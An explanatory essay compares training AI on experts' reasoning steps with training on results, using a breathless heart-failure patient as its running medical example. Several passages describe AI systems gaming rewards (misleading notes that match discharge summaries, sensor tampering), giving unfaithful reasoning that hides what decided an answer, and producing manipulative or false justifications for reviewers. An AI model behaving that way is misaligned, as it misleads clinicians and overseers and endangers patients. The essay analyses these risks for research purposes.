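# Should AI systems imitate how experts reason, or only match their results?

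## What it means to copy an expert's reasoning or only the result

Developers can train an AI system to do part of an expert's work by teaching it to follow the expert's steps, or by training it to reach the right result without specifying the steps. Machine-learning researchers call the first approach process supervision, which rewards or corrects the individual steps of a system's reasoning, and the second outcome supervision, which rewards only the final answer or result. The choice affects how often the system is right, whether anyone can check its reasons, and whether its users believe it. Medical diagnosis is a useful case for studying this choice because researchers have spent some fifty years working out how doctors diagnose and building programs to do it.

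In an invented case, a 74-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with shortness of breath and swollen ankles. She is known to have heart failure, a condition in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid collects in the lungs and legs. The doctor writes a differential diagnosis, a list of diseases that could explain her findings: worsening heart failure, pneumonia, a heart attack, and a blood clot in the lung. Heart failure seems to fit best, so the doctor records it as the diagnosis and prescribes a drug to clear the fluid. She doesn't improve, and the next day a CT scan with contrast dye shows a clot in her lung.

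This is an ordinary mistake. Douillet, Chouihed and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pulmonary Embolism and Respiratory Deterioration in Chronic Cardiopulmonary Disease* that a clot can produce all the symptoms of a flare-up of heart failure, and that heart failure makes clots more likely. They also cite a study of 116 emergency departments in which a previous diagnosis of heart failure raised the odds of an inappropriate work-up for a clot by about half. Chor (2025), in *Pulmonary Embolism in a Patient With Undifferentiated Dyspnoea*, describes a real patient much like her, a 76-year-old man with heart disease whose doctors first settled on heart failure and then found clots in both lungs. D-dimer, the usual blood test for clotting, does not settle the diagnosis either, because heart failure also raises D-dimer levels, according to *Reduced cardiac function and risk of venous thromboembolism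 in Asian countries*.

### Four things to train on

Suppose a hospital puts this woman's case into the training data for a diagnostic system. The case could supply any of four training signals.

| Training signal | For the breathless patient | What the system learns |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's steps | The doctor's written reasoning, from swollen ankles to heart failure | To reason as this doctor did, misjudgement included |
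| Approved steps | A supervising specialist's verdict on each step the system itself wrote | To take steps the specialist finds sound |
| The expert's answer | "Worsening heart failure" | To give the diagnosis this doctor would give |
| The verified outcome | The clot on the CT scan | To find the true cause, by whatever route |

Training a system on the doctor's steps or answer is expert imitation, but training it on approved steps is different, because a specialist can approve a step that no doctor would take. For example, the system might compare the woman's oxygen level with the readings from all nine of her earlier admissions for heart failure. If her level is lower than all of them, although her chest X-ray shows less fluid than usual, the system might conclude that fluid cannot explain her breathlessness. A busy emergency doctor would be unlikely to do this, but a specialist who read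 the step could still see that it was good.

Copying a doctor's steps also copies the doctor's opinions, which are sometimes hard to spot. Several standard scores for estimating clot risk include a question on whether a clot is the most likely diagnosis. Douillet and colleagues warn that chronic lung disease biases the answer, and known heart failure could plausibly do the same. The score looks like a measurement, but a system that learned to fill it in as doctors do would also learn their tendency to favor a disease the patient is already known to have.

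### How a language model learns from each signal

Many of the systems now being tested in medicine are language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Developers then train the model further, using methods described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025). In training by imitation, they supply examples of good responses and adjust the model's internal numbers to make each next word in the example more probable. A model trained on doctors' notes becomes more likely to write what a doctor would write, while one trained on examples that contain only a case and its diagnosis learns to go straight to the diagnosis.

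In training by reward, the model writes a response, a person or a program scores it, and an adjustment to the model makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Because this method doesn't need an example of the ideal response, it can teach a model to do things its trainers could not have demonstrated.

A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. For the breathless woman, it might be several paragraphs covering a differential diagnosis, the evidence for and against each disease, and a conclusion. Training can reward the conclusion alone or the steps. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an outcome reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not, while a process reward is a sum, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, with one score for each of T steps. The outcome reward is easy to compute when a program can check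 answers, but it doesn't show which step went wrong. Process rewards do, but they are harder to collect, and a badly specified one is easier for the model to exploit by learning to earn high scores without reasoning well.

When no simple program can do the scoring, developers train a reward model, which scores another model's answers or steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues trained one for mathematics on 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. It estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies those probabilities to score the whole solution. Ten steps at 95% each give a score of about 60%, so a long solution scores well only if every step has a very high probability of being correct. Lightman and colleagues used their reward model to pick the best of many finished solutions, not to retrain the model that wrote them, though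 developers can use a reward model for either purpose.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives an example of rewarding results alone. For the first version of their model, the developers rewarded correct final answers and a fixed layout, but did not constrain the content of the reasoning. The model became much better at competition mathematics, but its chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

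### Why "process or outcome" is too coarse

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran an early comparison of the two kinds of supervision, a contrast that the research group Ought had drawn for AI alignment. They used "process-based" for two different procedures. In one, they trained a model to copy solutions that people had written. In the other, people evaluated solutions the model had written and marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a false statement or a move that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Nobody asked these annotators whether a good mathematician would have taken the step. Lightman and colleagues likewise had labellers judge whether a step was correct and reasonable. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) describes the result as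 a chain of thought "endorsed by humans", which is a weaker standard than a chain of thought that humans would have produced.

Approval can be no better than the supervisor who gives it. A specialist who shared the emergency doctor's assumptions would pass the step from swollen ankles to heart failure, while one who had already seen the CT scan would probably mark it down. Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators the reference solution, and they acknowledge that a person who judges a step may really be judging where it leads. Approved steps can therefore carry a good deal of information about outcomes.

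The word "outcome" can mean either the expert's answer or the correct one. In school mathematics, the answer in the back of the book is both, so researchers who worked on mathematics had no reason to separate the two. In medicine they often differ. The case report *Concomitant coronary and pulmonary embolism associated with patent foramen ovale* cites a large autopsy study that found lung clots in 24.4% of patients who had died of cardiovascular disease. Doctors had failed to recognise 82% of those cases before death, and a system that reproduced their diagnoses perfectly would have missed the same cases. Autopsies exaggerate the rate of missed diagnoses, since patients whose clots doctors find and treat are more likely to live, but even a much lower rate would put many wrong answers into the training data.

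Verified outcomes are better than expert conclusions, but they are often missing, and the expert's judgement determines which cases have them. Douillet and colleagues describe a study of 198 hospital patients with severe heart failure, in which the treating doctors looked for a clot in only 36 and found clots in 18 of them. For the other 162, a record with no clot means only that nobody looked for one. A developer who labelled all 162 as "no clot" would be mistaking the doctors' suspicions for facts and training the system on them.

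Evaluations can also mix being right with agreeing with experts. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) describe Dr. CaBot, a system they built to emulate an expert presenting a difficult case. They tested it on referral letters for 72 patients whom earlier doctors had failed to diagnose, and report that it named the correct broad category of disease in 50. Further investigation had eventually produced a diagnosis for 26 of the patients, and CaBot named the category in 16 of those cases (62%). For the other 46, the researchers compared its answer with a diagnosis that specialists had suggested after reviewing the records, and the two agreed in 34 (74%). The total of 50 therefore combines cases in which the system was right with cases in which it agreed with experts who may have been wrong. The groups are too small to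 conclude much from the difference between the two percentages.

### Resembling an expert and giving the real reasons

Process fidelity is how closely a system's stated steps resemble an expert's. Faithfulness is how well a system's stated reasoning reflects what produced its answer. A system can be high in either one and low in the other.

Suppose the night doctor asks a language model for a second opinion on the breathless woman and mentions that a colleague suspects a clot. The model writes a textbook differential diagnosis, setting out the findings for and against each of the four candidates, and settles on the clot. The doctor then deletes the remark about the colleague and submits the same case again. This time the model writes a similar differential but settles on heart failure. The remark decided the answer, yet the model's written reasoning never mentioned it. The first diagnosis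 is correct, and an examiner who saw only that text would give it high marks, but the text does not explain how the model reached its answer. This example is invented, but *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) studied the same kind of influence in simulated chats and found that clinicians who shared their own view could steer a model toward either accurate or harmful recommendations.

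Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, make a closely related distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They call it dangerous to confuse the two, and suggest that where an explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. Uesato and colleagues caution that most of a model's reasoning may take place in its neural network's activity and need not match the words it writes.

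Matching an expert's written reasoning is easy to confuse with reasoning the way the expert does. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) scored ten models on their diagnoses and on process fidelity, or how closely their written reasoning matched an expert panel's. Across 3,033 combinations of case and model, the two scores never differed by three points or more, and the study concludes that this rules out superficial pattern-matching. It doesn't, because the models wrote their reasoning to justify their diagnoses. A model that picked a diagnosis by pattern-matching and then composed a suitable justification would produce equally close scores.

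Other researchers are more careful about this. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Agha, Jalil and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to grade models on 13 aspects of reasoning, and states that the instrument measures the quality of the written reasoning, not its faithfulness. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) explains that no checklist could measure both, because a response can be complete and correct even though the stated reasoning did not cause the answer. To find out whether it did, an experimenter has to intervene, as the night doctor did by deleting the remark.

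Dr. CaBot imitates expert reasoning closely enough that physicians often can't tell its case discussions from those of human experts. Before it discusses a case, the system retrieves two similar cases from a store of more than 6,000 as models of expert reasoning, then searches the medical literature for support. Buckley and colleagues showed five physicians 62 discussions, some by CaBot and some by human experts, and the physicians failed to identify the source of 46. One physician noted "Human speech patterns" in CaBot's text and "AI speech patterns" in the human's. The test shows that CaBot can write like an expert diagnostician, but it was not designed to determine whether the written argument produced the diagnosis.

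### Three claims, and why medicine can test them

People who want medical AI to reason as doctors do usually expect this to make it more reliable, more transparent and more trusted. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* makes all three claims within two paragraphs. But these qualities are separate, and a system could have one without another.

One argument for imitating experts' reasoning is that a system that reaches a right answer through faulty reasoning may get the next one wrong. Uesato and colleagues give an example from a model trained on final answers. Asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time, the model wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", then gave the correct total of 12. The faulty step didn't affect this answer, but one like it might in a harder problem.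 *DeepSeek-R1* argues instead that human examples cap a model's performance and keep it from finding better, non-human ways to reason. To decide between these positions in medicine, researchers need verified outcomes, because scoring systems against doctors' answers favors the system that imitates doctors, whether or not the doctors were right.

Written reasoning makes a model transparent only if it reflects how the model reached its answer. A familiar differential diagnosis is easier to follow than an unfamiliar one, and that has some value. But a doctor checking the model's reasoning about the breathless woman would look for errors in how it weighed her symptoms, and would find no mention of the colleague's remark.

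*Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) reports that poorly supported reasoning lowered physicians' trust in a model even when its diagnosis appeared correct, and recommends that systems follow the physicians' own line of inquiry. This could well increase trust, but it could do so even if the system were no more accurate than before, and the extra trust would then put patients at risk.

Researchers can test all of this in medicine because it has expert steps, expert answers and, sometimes, verified outcomes for the same patients. Since 1923, the *New England Journal of Medicine* has published case conferences in which a physician reasons through a hard case in front of colleagues, and Buckley and colleagues drew on 7,102 of them. Patients' records contain many doctors' answers, and for some patients, scans, operations and autopsies show who was right. Mathematics has answer keys, but experts rarely disagree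 with them. In long-term policy, experts may wait decades to learn the result.

The journal's conferences are a flawed record of experts' steps because they are teaching exercises, which Buckley and colleagues describe as highly curated demonstrations of an idealised process. A system that copied them exactly would learn how experts present a diagnosis to an audience, which may differ from how they reach one at the bedside.

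## Theoretical arguments for training on steps or on results

Much of the theory on this choice comes from researchers who worry about AI systems that may outgrow their supervisors, and not all of it carries over to medicine. Stuhlmüller and Byun set out the best-known argument for process supervision in 2022 on behalf of Ought, which was building an AI research assistant. It has five parts:

- Supervising steps lets people use AI on tasks where they can't observe results, such as forecasting a policy's effects over decades.
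- Systems trained on results will eventually learn to game whatever measure of results their developers use, perhaps catastrophically.
- Both ways of building systems tend to entrench themselves, and training on results does so more strongly.
- Nobody knows yet which approach the most powerful systems will use.
- Developers should therefore push for process supervision now.

The easiest argument to accept for training on steps is that it can be done when results aren't available. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. Ought wanted people to be able to trust AI systems for the same kind of reason. Developers would break a long task into short ones that each make sense alone, and people would demonstrate or grade each of them. For example, to find out whether iron supplements would help someone, a system would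 search for studies, discard those with a high risk of bias, and combine the rest. A person can check each of these steps without waiting to see whether the supplements work.

This leaves open how anyone knows that the steps are good. The telescope's engineers had tested its components, and reviewers discard biased trials because such trials have misled people before. Experts usually approve of a step because of results seen elsewhere, so their approval may be weak evidence in fields where they have rarely learned whether they were right. In diagnosis, doctors learn this only some of the time. A CT scan can show within a day whether the breathless woman has a clot, but a doctor who sends her home may never hear that she had one.

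Gaming is a worry because it is hard to write down everything one wants. Developers can't specify a goal like "cause no side effects we would dislike if we understood them", so they reward a proxy, which can't fully separate what is good from what only seems good. If tampering with a sensor is the easiest way to get a high score, Ought expects a capable enough system to do it eventually.

The same problem can arise in medicine without any scheming by the system. Suppose a hospital rewards a system whenever its diagnosis matches the one on the discharge summary. A woman is breathless because of a blood clot, but the system writes an early note describing her condition as a typical flare-up of heart failure. The ward staff believe the note and order no scan, so nobody finds the clot. The discharge summary records heart failure, which matches the system's diagnosis, so the system is rewarded.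 Training then makes such notes more common because they score well.

The claim about entrenchment is weaker. Ought argues that developers can nearly always improve a system's score by training all its parts together, which leaves no part with a clear function. It suggests that a process-based system could resist this because one of its components would reject changes that made the system harder to understand. A reader of the post asked why anyone would build in such a rule while under pressure to get better results. The objection seems right, and Ought concedes that end-to-end training had already displaced more structured systems in computer vision and language.

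Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) made a similar case by comparing training to coaching. Someone who learns by trial and error will settle on any low-effort strategy that works, while someone with an expert coach practises the coach's methods and later asks the coach about new ones. Coached learning starts as imitation of an expert and becomes training on approved steps. Anthropic expected people to keep understanding what systems trained this way do, because a system would have to justify each step to be rewarded for it. People could also penalise steps that involved deception or gaining resources, whatever the result. Anthropic thought this approach might be the most promising path to safe and transparent systems "up to and somewhat beyond human-level capabilities".

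### What happens between the steps

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, questions whether supervising steps really supervises the process. In his example, an AI system is looking for a way to make cheaper lidar, the laser sensors used in some cars. It alternates between thinking and printing a step, such as a list of the technical approaches and the cost of their parts. The printed steps look like an orderly process to a reviewer, but each one is the result of thinking that the reviewer can't see. Training rewards that thinking for producing steps that reviewers like. Byrnes calls the term "process-based" almost a shell game, because developers are still selecting by results, with the reviewer's approval as the result.

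A system trained this way will learn to print steps that look better than they are. Byrnes expects its explanations to grow more elaborate and gradually become manipulative, and even to include false claims where reviewers can't check. He was examining Holden Karnofsky's version of process supervision. Karnofsky argued that this is not the sort of tendency that leads to an AI escaping human control, and Byrnes agreed. But a persuasive justification for a wrong diagnosis is already a serious harm in a hospital, so their conclusion may satisfy only people whose main fear is an AI takeover.

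One reply is to limit how much hidden thinking a system does between steps. Ought favors this, on the grounds that a system has little opportunity to hide anything if it computes little between steps. Byrnes grants that the limit would ease his fears, but doubts that a system so restricted could do much useful work.

Byrnes also argues more broadly that training on steps limits a system's ability. If the system earns rewards only for steps that its reviewers appreciate, it won't learn to take good steps for reasons they can't follow, as the Go program AlphaGo did with move 37. Reviewers may also lack context. Suppose a system that has spent months designing an airplane proposes asking a supplier at what temperature it tempers its steel bolts. This could be an excellent idea, but a reviewer would need to know a lot about the design to tell. To train the system well, Byrnes argues, a reviewer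 must be able to pick that proposal out of perhaps a million that look much like it, not just confirm that it is good.

Developers can give reviewers AI assistants and more time. Byrnes thinks this helps, but he also thinks the review might take nearly as much work as redoing the project. This objection has less force in diagnosis than in engineering, because a specialist can reread one patient's record in an hour or so. Byrnes limits his claim to future AI systems that learn by trial and error using an internal model of the world. For the systems of 2023, he allowed that process supervision might not reduce ability, and might even increase it.

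### Rewarding foresight without rewarding distant results

The scheme that Byrnes describes now has the name MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", which Farquhar and colleagues used for it in a 2025 paper. It works like this:

1. The system thinks for a limited time in a closed setting, where it can't send messages or otherwise affect the world.
2. It proposes one action, such as sending an email or ordering a test.
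3. For a small sample of proposals, a reviewer judges how sensible the action looks before anyone carries it out. The reviewer can consider its likely effects far into the future.
4. The reviewer's score adjusts only the thinking that the system has done since its previous action.
5. The action goes ahead and the cycle starts again.

MONA's optimization is myopic because each reward applies only to the latest action and not to earlier ones, but the reviewer can consider whatever long-term effects they foresee when deciding whether to approve an action. Annotators who label steps in mathematics judge whether a line of reasoning is correct, whereas a MONA reviewer judges whether an action is a good idea. The thinking behind that action may be an hour long and unreadable.

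If training rewards a match with the discharge summary, it also rewards the misleading note about heart failure that helped produce the match. Under MONA, a reviewer scores the note when it is written, based on whether anyone should write it before ruling out a clot. Later events on the ward can't raise that score. The system may still learn to fool a reviewer with a single note, but training no longer rewards it for influencing the discharge summary.

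The drawback is that the system learns only what its reviewers can foresee. Byrnes compares the system to an employee who doesn't care whether anyone replies to their emails, because they believe each time that the world will end when they press Send and that the boss will then judge the email.

He expects particular trouble with gathering information. In one of his examples, a system asks to spend $225 on a laser safety standard because it is unsure of the rules. The reviewer can't tell whether it really is unsure, so training favors requests that look useful over requests that would clear up the system's own confusion. This is a real problem in medicine, because much of diagnosis is choosing the next test. It is probably smaller there than in his example, since the case for a test rests mostly on findings that the reviewer can read too. But if an odd sequence of tests found more clots,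 a system trained on verified outcomes could discover this by itself, while one trained with MONA would have to wait until its reviewers discovered it and changed their scores.

Byrnes accepts that the scheme stops training from rewarding small, unnoticed grabs for power, as intended. But he doesn't think it would prevent a system from forming its own long-term goals.

### How many examples each kind of training needs

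Other theoretical work concerns how much data a learner needs. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, a learner given only final results needs a limited amount of extra data compared with one given a verdict on every step. This holds even though a final result seems to carry far less information, since any one of twenty steps could have caused a wrong diagnosis.

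The analysis models a task as a sequence of H steps. At each step the system is in some situation, takes an action and earns a reward, and the outcome is the sum of these rewards. A learner with process data sees every reward, while a learner with outcome data sees only the total. The method finds step rewards that add up to the totals in past records, then passes them to an ordinary algorithm that needs step rewards.

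Whether this works depends on coverage, which is how well the records represent what the new system will do. For each action in each situation, such as ordering a CT scan for a breathless patient with a clear chest X-ray, coverage is measured by the ratio of how often the new system would take that action to how often the doctors in the records did. The largest such ratio is the coverage coefficient C, so a lower C means better coverage. If the new system would order the scan and the doctors never did for such patients, the ratio is infinite, and the records can't be used to tell what the scan would have achieved.

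The same ratio for whole sequences of actions can be vastly larger. Suppose the doctors chose at random between two options at each of 20 steps, the new system always picks the first, and the choice doesn't affect what situation comes next. The ratio for any single step is 2, but for the whole sequence it is 2²⁰, or more than a million. The conventional view was that learning from outcomes meant paying this larger price. Jia and colleagues proved that the smaller one is enough. With N records, the error in estimating how well the new system will do is at most of the order of

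H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / N),

where |R| is the number of reward rules under consideration and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails.

The proof is difficult because errors can cancel. The fitted rewards might overrate step 3, underrate step 9 and still give the right total. But in the records, many different beginnings lead to the same situation, and many different endings follow from it. If the totals are nearly right for all these combinations, the error must be nearly the same for every beginning, and nearly the same for every ending. Large errors in situations that appear often in the records would therefore show up in the totals.

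Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from outcomes is no harder statistically than learning from steps, "up to polynomial factors" in the number of steps. Those factors can be large. In their formula, keeping the error fixed requires the number of training examples to grow with the cube of the number of steps, which is 8,000 for 20 steps. This is an upper limit, and the number actually needed may be far lower.

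The theorem is also least helpful for language models. When each fragment of text counts as a step, the situation is everything written so far, so two chains of thought share a situation only if they are identical up to that point. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of steps is then essentially as demanding as coverage of whole sequences. Their theorem also concerns total reward, so a system that reaches correct diagnoses through unsound steps fully satisfies it.

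A follow-up paper, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), extended the near-equivalence to systems that gather their own data as they learn, again under a coverage condition. It also showed that the near-equivalence can fail even in a problem with only two steps. In its example, the reward depends on d features, and the number of attempts needed grows roughly with d² for a learner that sees the reward for each step, but exponentially with d for one that sees only the total.

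Developers can also calculate step scores from results, using an advantage function. An action's advantage is the expected result if the system takes that action and then behaves as usual, minus the expected result if it behaves as usual from that point. If a system usually has a 60% chance of diagnosing the breathless woman correctly, and a 90% chance once it has ordered the scan, ordering the scan has an advantage of 0.3. Jia and colleagues proved that rewarding each step by its advantage leads to the same best behavior as rewarding the final result. Some developers reward the 90% itself, but a system can then earn rewards by passing through promising situations on its way to a bad result.

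To estimate a step's advantage, developers restart the system many times from the same point and count how often it succeeds. They can do this with written reasoning about a fixed record, but not with the treatment of a real patient, whose condition can't be reset. Because no expert reviews the steps, a high score means only that a step tends to lead to the right answer, and a specialist might still consider it unsound.

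In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, Guo (2026) considers a learner that must judge whether a finished chain of n steps reaches the right answer. Guo derives that a learner who sees only final results needs more examples than one who sees step labels, by a factor of order n/ln n, where ln is the natural logarithm. The value of n/ln n is about 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100.

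The gap exists only if two systems can give the same answers equally often while differing in their intermediate steps, which Guo calls chain non-redundancy. For example, twenty systems could have the same overall accuracy but each be weak at a different step. Step labels show directly which step is weak, while someone who sees only final results has to search for it.

On competition mathematics problems averaging 14.3 steps, Guo measured a factor of 4.8. The formula, n/ln n, predicts 5.4, or about 4.1 after allowing for mistakes in the labels. This measurement is more convincing than the derivation. The theorem gives an upper limit on the error with step labels and a lower limit without them, but for T examples both are proportional to n/T apart from a logarithm. Their ratio is therefore a ratio of logarithms, which is much smaller than n/ln n.

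Even if the formula is right, it doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues. Their theorem is about choosing actions, and they disregard any gap that grows no faster than a power of the number of steps. Guo's theorem is about judging finished chains, and n/ln n grows more slowly than n, so they would disregard a gap of this size. The assumptions also differ. Near-equivalence needs good coverage, while Guo's gap disappears without chain non-redundancy.

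The saving is also smaller than the factor of 6.7 suggests, because process supervision needs a label for every step. If each example has 20 steps, a developer who collects 6.7 times fewer examples still pays for about three times as many labels. Process supervision then saves money only if judging a step costs less than a third as much as establishing a result. In medicine, either method could be cheaper, because an autopsy costs far more than a few minutes of a specialist's time, while a scan already in the record costs nothing extra.

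### When training on results produces sound steps

Training on results can sometimes teach a model to check steps, even without step labels in the training data. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to judge other systems' reasoning. The judge reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, then labels each step valid or invalid and predicts whether the final answer is right. It earns a reward of 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, whatever it wrote about the steps. They reason that a judge that spots the faulty step will more often predict the result correctly, so training should reinforce careful checking.

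They support this with an inequality from information theory. The information about step validity in the judge's written thinking is at least

The formula subtracts two terms from the uncertainty about the result before thinking: a penalty for the judge's errors, and the uncertainty about the result that would remain if the judge knew which steps were valid.

A bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Suppose a mathematics solution is equally likely to be right or wrong, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the judge errs on 5% of solutions, at most 0.29 bits remain after its verdict. Suppose also that knowing which steps are valid would leave perhaps 0.1 bits. The judge's thinking must then contain at least 1 − 0.29 − 0.1 = 0.61 bits of information about which steps are valid. The inequality doesn't guarantee that the judge's step labels are correct, and it applies to a model that checks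 reasoning, not to one that produces it.

The guarantee fails if the judge can predict the result from a shortcut in the input, because its thinking then has little uncertainty left to resolve. It also fails if steps and results are only loosely linked. Fan and colleagues saw signs of both problems. In mathematics, their best judge's score for finding the first wrong step rose from 60 to 85 out of 100. On tasks where an AI agent uses tools and searches for information, average scores for the three models they tested rose by only 2.5 to 5.4 points. They attribute the smaller gains to a looser link, since an agent can fail by overlooking something without taking any step that is clearly wrong. One weaker model kept getting better at predicting results while its judgements of steps peaked early and then declined, probably because it had found a shortcut.

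Both problems can arise when a system gets the breathless woman's diagnosis right by luck. Suppose her record shows that a doctor has already ordered a CT scan to look for a clot. In the study of severe heart failure patients described earlier, half of those whom doctors investigated for a clot had one, so the order is a strong clue. A system could diagnose a clot from the order and earn its reward without weighing her symptoms. More training cases of the same kind wouldn't correct this, because the clue would keep working. The clue would fail only when someone asked the system whether to order the scan in the first place.

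Now suppose the record contains no such clue. The system reasons that swelling in both ankles suggests clots in both legs, and that a clot has therefore reached her lung. The reasoning is poor because swelling on both sides fits heart failure better, but the scan shows a clot and the system earns its reward. Imagine that half of a system's chains of reasoning are sound, and that sound chains reach the right diagnosis 80% of the time and unsound ones 40%. A third of the rewards then go to unsound reasoning. With these invented figures, Fan and colleagues' inequality guarantees at most 0.12 bits of information about the steps, and none unless the judge gets more than 98% of its predictions right.

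Training on results can still teach sound reasoning, even without a guarantee. In this example, sound reasoning earns rewards twice as often as unsound reasoning, so over thousands of patients, training should come to favor it. This depends on the unsound reasoning reducing accuracy. If a faulty step happens not to reduce accuracy among one hospital's patients, it earns as much reward as a sound one, and training does nothing to discourage it before the system is used on different patients.

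## Studies of doctors thinking aloud

Training a system on an expert's steps assumes that someone can find out what the steps are. In the early 1970s, two groups of researchers tried to learn how good doctors reason when they diagnose, so that they could teach it to students. Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka worked at Michigan State University, and Howard Barrows, Geoffrey Norman and colleagues at McMaster University in Canada. Both groups watched doctors and students examine standardised patients, people trained to present the same illness in the same way each time. The Michigan State participants thought aloud as they worked, while those at McMaster watched a video of the consultation afterwards and described what they had been thinking.

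Practising doctors considered diagnoses before they had a full set of facts, although many textbooks and teachers told them to gather the facts first. Barrows, Norman and colleagues (1982), in *The clinical reasoning of randomly selected physicians in general medical practice*, studied 62 consultations by 18 family physicians and 19 general internists. These doctors consistently thought of several possible diagnoses early on and then chose questions to help them decide between them, which researchers call the hypothetico-deductive method. With the breathless woman, a doctor might think of heart failure, pneumonia and a clot within minutes, then ask about fever because pneumonia often causes it.

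Norman (2005), in *Research in clinical reasoning*, recalls that students and doctors at every level formed hypotheses within a few minutes and then tested them. Experts had better hypotheses than novices, but didn't have more of them or form them sooner. The accuracy of these early hypotheses strongly predicted the accuracy of the final diagnosis. Neufeld, Norman and colleagues (1981), in *Clinical problem-solving by medical students*, observed 22 students once a year until their first year after graduation, and compared three classes of students with practising doctors. Diagnoses improved with education, but most measures of the reasoning process stayed the same. The only process measure related to both education and results was a score for the content of the hypotheses, which is arguably a measure of knowledge.

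Success on one case also predicted success on the next only weakly. Norman puts the typical correlation between cases at 0.1 to 0.3, so performance on one case explains only 1% to 9% of the variation in performance on another. Elstein named this content specificity, and Schmidt and Mamede (2020), in *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, report that it holds even for cases within one specialty. Noise must explain part of the low correlations, because a single case is a very short test. But if experts owed their success mainly to a general method, it should have helped them on every case, and the correlations should have been higher.

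The two projects were not entirely independent, since Barrows worked briefly with Shulman and Elstein in 1969 (Barrows and Tamblyn, 1980). Still, both had set out to find an expert process, so the result went against their hopes.

### What experts have that students lack

Researchers next looked at memory, because it had explained so much about expertise in chess. After seeing a mid-game position for five seconds, an expert player can typically put about 80% of the pieces back in place, and by one estimate a chess master remembers 50,000 positions. Most studies found that expert doctors didn't have similarly good recall of patients' details. *On Acquiring Expertise in Medicine* (Schmidt and Boshuizen, 1993) describes a Dutch study in which fourth- and fifth-year students recalled almost twice as many items from a case as second-year students, but family doctors recalled significantly fewer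 than the older students. Norman's explanation is that a chess player has to keep track of every piece, while a doctor gains little by remembering everything about a patient.

Schmidt and Boshuizen add that students remember more because they work harder to understand the case. They describe an experiment on endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining and valves. Fourth-year students tried to explain nearly every finding using basic biology. Specialists in internal medicine mentioned only a few findings and explained them with terms like "sepsis", "aorta insufficiency" (a leaking heart valve) and "embolisms". They didn't mention bacteria entering the bloodstream, settling on the valve and inflaming it, though these steps are part of the explanation. When the researchers cut the time for studying the case, the students lost their advantage in recall.

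On this theory, each term the specialists use stands for a chain of causes that they once had to work through and no longer spell out. Schmidt and Boshuizen call this encapsulated knowledge. Alternatively, experts may have forgotten their basic science, or may remember it but no longer use it. Boshuizen and Schmidt (1992) tested these possibilities in *On the Role of Biomedical Knowledge in Clinical Reasoning*, using a case of pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas. Twenty people with different levels of training thought aloud as they read the findings from a set of cards, and afterwards explained what had caused the findings.

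The experts hadn't forgotten the biology, since they knew it in more detail than the other participants. The overlap between participants' spoken thoughts and their later explanations rose from 14.9% among novices to 56.2% among experts, whereas it should have been small among experts if they had stopped using the biology. That fits encapsulation, although twenty people is a small sample, and overlap is only indirect evidence of what an expert was thinking while making the diagnosis.

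Encapsulation also explains why experts go back to basic science when a case is hard enough. Norman compares this to arithmetic. Someone who has memorised the answer to 14 × 14 doesn't need the rules of multiplication, but would need them for a multiplication they had never seen. In an experiment with very difficult kidney cases, specialists used far more basic science than novices and were much more successful. Kidney diagnosis often depends on complicated relationships among laboratory results, and the specialist may never have seen a rare combination. Schmidt and Boshuizen describe experts returning to causes in the same way when they tackled cases outside their own specialty.

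An illness script is a doctor's mental picture of a disease. It has three parts: the conditions that make the disease more likely, what goes wrong in the body, and the signs and symptoms that follow. A script for a clot in the lung might include recent surgery or a long spell in bed, a clot that travels from a leg vein and blocks an artery in the lung, and sudden breathlessness with a fast pulse. Much of what experts know concerns the first part, the kind of person who gets the disease.

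Schmidt and Boshuizen describe two experiments on the first part of the script. Family doctors saw a patient's main complaint, a photograph, and a chart with details such as age, occupation and previous illnesses. In the second experiment, experienced doctors made twice as many correct diagnoses as inexperienced ones when they had all this information. When they saw only the complaint, the experienced doctors made about half as many correct diagnoses as before, while the inexperienced doctors did only slightly worse. Most of the experienced doctors' advantage on this task therefore came from details that a student might consider background. Experienced doctors may well have other advantages later in a consultation, since the doctors in these experiments gave only a first impression.

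A more recent study of illness scripts is weaker evidence than it looks. *Diagnostic Reasoning by Expert Clinicians* (Kumar, Ferguson et al., 2021) compared 17 internists whom colleagues had named as outstanding diagnosticians with 19 of their peers. On a questionnaire about how they think, the groups differed significantly on only one of four elements of reasoning, the search for and selection of illness scripts (p = 0.029). With four independent comparisons, there is about a one in nine chance that at least one would produce a p-value this low by chance. The questionnaire also records how doctors believe they think, which may differ from how they actually think.

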